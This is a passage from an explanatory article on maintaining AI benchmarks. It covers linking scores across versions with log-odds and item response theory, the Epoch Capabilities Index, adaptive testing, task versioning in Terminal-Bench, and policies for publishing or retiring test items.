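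Running the archive also costs money. If 20 new models come out in a year and each attempt costs $1, running each model once on 1,000 retired items costs $20,000. Using a random sample of 100 items instead costs $2,000. For a model that solves 97% of the archive, the sample has a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a serious decline.

### Linking two versions

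Scores from two versions of a benchmark can go on one scale if some models have taken both. Suppose models A and B both take an old version and a harder new one. The table converts their scores to log-odds, the natural logarithm of the success rate divided by the failure rate.

| Model | Version 1 | Log-odds | Version 2 | Log-odds | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 2.20 | 40% | −0.41 | 2.60 |
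| B | 95% | 2.94 | 60% | 0.41 | 2.54 |

On average, A and B's log-odds are about 2.57 higher on version 1 than on version 2. A later model, C, takes only version 2 and scores 75%, which is 1.10 in log-odds. Adding 2.57 gives 3.67, which corresponds to about 97.5% on version 1. Percentage points wouldn't work here because A and B scored an average of 42.5 points higher on version 1, and adding that to C's score would give 117.5%.

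The calculation assumes that both versions measure the same ability and separate models equally sharply. A designer can relax the second assumption by fitting a slope as well as a shift, which gives C 97.3%. But two models determine a slope and a shift exactly, so checking the fit requires a third model.

The estimate is also fairly uncertain. If each version has 100 items and the errors are independent, the 95% interval for the shift is about 1.9 to 3.2. That puts C between 95.5% and 98.6% on version 1, before allowing for the error in C's own score.

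If A and B had both scored 100% on version 1, their log-odds would be infinite and the shift couldn't be computed. Replacing 100% with a slightly lower number doesn't solve the problem, because the shift then depends on the number chosen. Using 99.9% gives 6.9, while 99% gives 4.6.

Links between scores on the old and new versions become unreliable even before scores reach 100%. On a 100-item benchmark, failing one more item lowers a model's log-odds by 0.11 if it had scored 90%, but by 0.70 if it had scored 99%. The designer should therefore run the same models on both versions while those models still fail a reasonable number of the old items.

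Strong models score 100% on an archive of unanimously solved items, so their results can't show how scores on those items relate to scores on the new ones. Results from weaker models can, provided those models solve some of the retired items and some of the new ones. A designer who wants to compare strong models across versions should also keep some items that those models sometimes fail.

### Joining dozens of benchmarks

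Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) extended this idea to 179 models and 38 benchmarks in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They had 1,324 scores, covering less than a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They excluded models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, since a model helps little in linking benchmarks unless it has taken several. They used the two-parameter IRT formula given earlier, with whole benchmarks in place of items. Each model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, which controls how quickly scores rise with capability.

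The scores alone don't determine the scale. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty doesn't change the predictions, and neither does doubling them all and halving every slope, so the researchers have to choose a zero point and a unit. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's regularly updated version of this method, sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates why the slopes matter with two benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, that have the same estimated difficulty. Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes a gain of about 35 ECI points on WeirdML but only 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI separates models of similar ability more sharply but is useful over a narrower range of ability.

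Epoch AI's index includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. Scores near 0% or 100% don't count toward those four, but they are still used for models that qualify. Epoch AI added some old benchmarks, using scores from developers' reports, because a wider range of difficulty makes the estimates more precise. The index now uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

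The joined scale can show trends that no single benchmark covers. Epoch AI estimates that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. There is also some evidence that the scale measures something real. Ho and colleagues used it to predict METR's "time horizons", the length of tasks, in human working time, that models can complete at a given success rate. Their estimates explained 85% of the variation, compared with a median of 62% for 18 individual benchmarks.

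One number can't capture everything about a model, though. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Ho and colleagues also think their method overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models had done well on them. The same problem arises when a benchmark is linked while nearly every model still scores close to zero.

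The distances between models are less reliable than their order. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) used a similar scale to estimate that the quality-adjusted price of AI was falling by 0.73 log points a year, or about 52%. Leaving out benchmarks flagged for possible contamination barely changed the models' ranking (a correlation of 0.998), but it moved the price trend by 0.49 log points a year, two-thirds of the original estimate. Dropping old benchmarks can therefore change the apparent rate of progress considerably without changing which model ranks first.

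Epoch AI also refits the index as new results arrive, so a model's score can change even if its own results haven't. Anyone citing an ECI score should give its date, and an archive should keep the earlier estimates.

### What Artificial Analysis keeps

Artificial Analysis launched a Progress Index alongside version 5 of its main index to track capability on one continuous scale. It describes the Progress Index as an IRT-based estimate that makes models released years apart comparable. In the launch announcement, it didn't list the evaluations behind the estimate, explain how it fixed the scale or give margins of error. Without these details, outsiders can't tell how much the comparison with older models depends on retired tests.

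Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* uses the new index to chart the cost of reaching particular levels of capability. These charts should be less sensitive to Zhu's problem, because the cheapest model above a threshold depends mainly on which models pass it, not on how far apart their scores are.

Artificial Analysis is more open about what happens to its retired evaluations. It keeps their methods online for historical comparison, but doesn't treat all the evaluations the same way.

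| What happens after removal from the main index | Examples |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis still runs new models on it | GPQA Diamond, IFBench, τ³-Banking |
| A newer version replaces it | Terminal-Bench Hard, Terminal-Bench 2.1, the original CritPt |
| Artificial Analysis stops reporting it actively | MATH-500, AIME 2025, MMLU-Pro, LiveCodeBench |

Continuing to run GPQA Diamond lets future researchers compare new models with old ones, and each run requires 198 multiple-choice questions. But the label "legacy" doesn't show which tests are still in use. *AI Model Evaluations*, Artificial Analysis' catalogue of its tests, labels 15 evaluations as legacy. They include τ³-Banking, which is still run on new models, but not GPQA Diamond, which the methodology page lists as legacy. The date each test was last run on a model would be more informative.

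### Giving each model the items that suit it

Adaptive testing spares a designer the choice between keeping and removing an item, because it gives each model different items from a shared bank. Weak models get mostly easy items and strong models get mostly hard ones. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) tested such a method, called Fluid Benchmarking.

1. They fitted a two-parameter IRT formula to the results of 102 language models, to estimate each item's difficulty and discrimination.
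2. A new model answers one item, and the system estimates its ability.
3. The system picks the unused item with the most Fisher information at that ability, and updates the estimate after the model answers.
4. This continues until the model has answered a set number of items. Its score is the final ability estimate, which is comparable with the scores of models that took other items.

Suppose every item has a discrimination of 1, and the system starts with a standard bell curve for the model's ability, centred on 0. If the model solves an item of difficulty 0, the estimate rises to about 0.4, so the next item is the one with difficulty closest to 0.4. If it fails, the estimate falls to about −0.4 and the next item is easier.

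Hofmann and colleagues tried this on six models at many points during their training, using six benchmarks that included MMLU, GSM8K and HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning. The table compares adaptive testing with the usual accuracy score on random items. "Rank error" is how many places off they were when they used one benchmark to predict a model's rank on another that tests the same skill. "Fluctuation" is how much the score jumped around during training. Lower is better for both.

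| Items used | Rank error, random | Rank error, adaptive | Fluctuation, random | Fluctuation, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.0 | 10.1 | 29.0 | 10.7 |
| 50 | 15.2 | 8.8 | 19.1 | 6.5 |
| 100 | 16.9 | 8.7 | 19.8 | 6.1 |
| 500 | 9.1 | 8.3 | 10.2 | 4.9 |

The method combines IRT scoring with adaptive item selection. With 100 random items, switching from accuracy to an IRT score cut the rank error from 16.9 to 10.6 but barely reduced the fluctuation. Most of the reduction in fluctuation came from choosing the items adaptively.

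The study also compared adaptive testing with the SMART filter, which permanently removes most easy items. With the same number of items, adaptive testing had a slightly lower rank error (14.0 compared with 15.9) and much less fluctuation (2.8 compared with 10.0).

Adaptive testing also avoided defective items. A random set of 100 MMLU questions contained an average of 0.75 known labelling errors, while an adaptive set contained 0.01. Mislabelled items often have low discrimination, so the system rarely picks them.

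An evaluation can also stop once its estimate is precise enough. In one example on HellaSwag, the number of items needed ranged from about 20 early in training to over 80 midway through.

These results may not carry over fully to the strongest models. Adaptive testing should help most when ability varies widely, as it does over the course of a model's training. Five leading models of similar ability would all receive much the same hard items, so the gain over a fixed hard set would be smaller.

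The bank also has to keep growing. Items that none of the original 102 models solved all get about the same maximum difficulty, because there are no results to distinguish them. A much stronger model would soon reach those items, and its score would mean little until someone refitted the formula with newer results. If it solved them all, the designer would need harder items.

Refitting is difficult when few comparable models exist. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, simulated 18,000 conditions based on six benchmarks. They found that traditional fitting methods could become impractical on large benchmarks, while faster ones could give unreliable rankings and item estimates when there were few models or their abilities were unevenly spread. A designer with seven leading models therefore has reason to be cautious about adaptive testing,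 and could also collect results from many weaker models.

### Reuse, regrade or rerun

Rerunning every model after each correction to a benchmark would be very expensive. Terminal-Bench's *Continuous Benchmarks* proposes avoiding most of that work by giving each task its own version number, as programmers do with software. The size of a change to a task determines what happens to past results.

| Change to a task | What it covers | Past results |
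|---|---|---|
| Patch | Changes that don't meaningfully affect scores, such as fixing a typo | Reuse |
| Minor | Changes to the grader, if it runs separately from the model's working environment | Regrade the saved work |
| Major | Significant changes to the environment in which the model works | Run the models again |

Suppose a benchmark has 66 tasks with three attempts each, or 198 attempts per model. A new version leaves 50 tasks unchanged or only patched, makes minor changes to 10, and makes major changes to six. For each model, the designer can reuse 150 results, regrade 30 and rerun only 18. A model that is no longer available can't be rerun on the six tasks with major changes, but it can still be compared with newer models on the other 60.

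The version number of the whole benchmark follows the largest change to any task, and each leaderboard belongs to one version. This matters when a designer drops saturated tasks. Old results stay valid, so no model needs to run again, but scores fall. Putting the new scores on the same chart as older ones would wrongly suggest that the models got worse.

The Terminal-Bench team also recommends inexpensive checks for new or changed tasks, and these checks would suit an archive too. The reference solution should pass, and an agent that does nothing should fail. If the reference solution stops passing, something in the task or its software has probably broken. Agents told to cheat should also fail, though that check costs more to run.

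### Publish retired items or keep them private?

Publishing retired items lets outsiders check them for errors and test their own models. But developers often train models on text from the internet, so future models may learn the answers, which would make the items much less useful for linking.

Suppose version 1 in the earlier example had leaked before A and B took it, and that without the leak they would have scored 80% and 90% instead of 90% and 95%. The true shift between versions would then be 1.79 rather than 2.57, and C's 75% would correspond to 94.7% on version 1 rather than 97.5%. The two models' shifts agree closely in both cases, so comparing them wouldn't reveal the leak.

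Keeping everything private prevents this kind of leak but makes errors harder to find. Outsiders also have to trust the designer's description of the items. Publishing a sample is a compromise, but retired items make a poor sample because they are easier than those still in the benchmark.

When Artificial Analysis updated AA-Omniscience, it replaced the public set of questions. It adjusted the new set so that models' accuracy, hallucination rates and overall performance would be consistent with those on the private questions. Outsiders can therefore see questions of representative difficulty while most of the benchmark stays private.

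A matched public set can also help detect leaks. If a model scores about 50% on a public set of 600 questions and a private set of 3,000, the standard error of the difference is about 2.2 points. A score five or more points higher on the public set would be hard to explain by chance and would suggest that the model had learned some of the public answers, though a smaller leak could go unnoticed.

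The best policy for most benchmarks is probably to publish a matched sample and keep the rest private, including retired items that may still be useful for linking scores between versions. The designer can publish those retired items once enough models have been tested on both the old version and its replacement.

### When to retire a benchmark

Few organisations seem to publish precise rules for retiring a whole benchmark. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GPQA Diamond from its main index because the benchmark was saturated, but gave no threshold. It had delayed updates to keep the index stable during several major model launches, so the timing depended partly on convenience for readers. The Terminal-Bench team plans to drop saturated tasks but doesn't define saturation in its proposal. Epoch AI prefers to add unsaturated benchmarks but also keeps old ones to cover a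 wider range of ability.

A useful rule would state which models the benchmark is meant to compare and what score or statistical test triggers retirement. It would also state whether new models will still be run on the old test, and for how long. Safety tests need a different rule, since a perfect score may be what the designer wants.

The rule should also require scores that link the old version to its replacement. For example, a designer could retire the old version only after at least five models of varying strength have scored between 10% and 90% on both versions, which is the range Epoch AI uses for its index. In the worked example, A's 90% is at the edge of that range and B's 95% is outside it, so the designer should have started linking the two versions earlier or included some weaker models.
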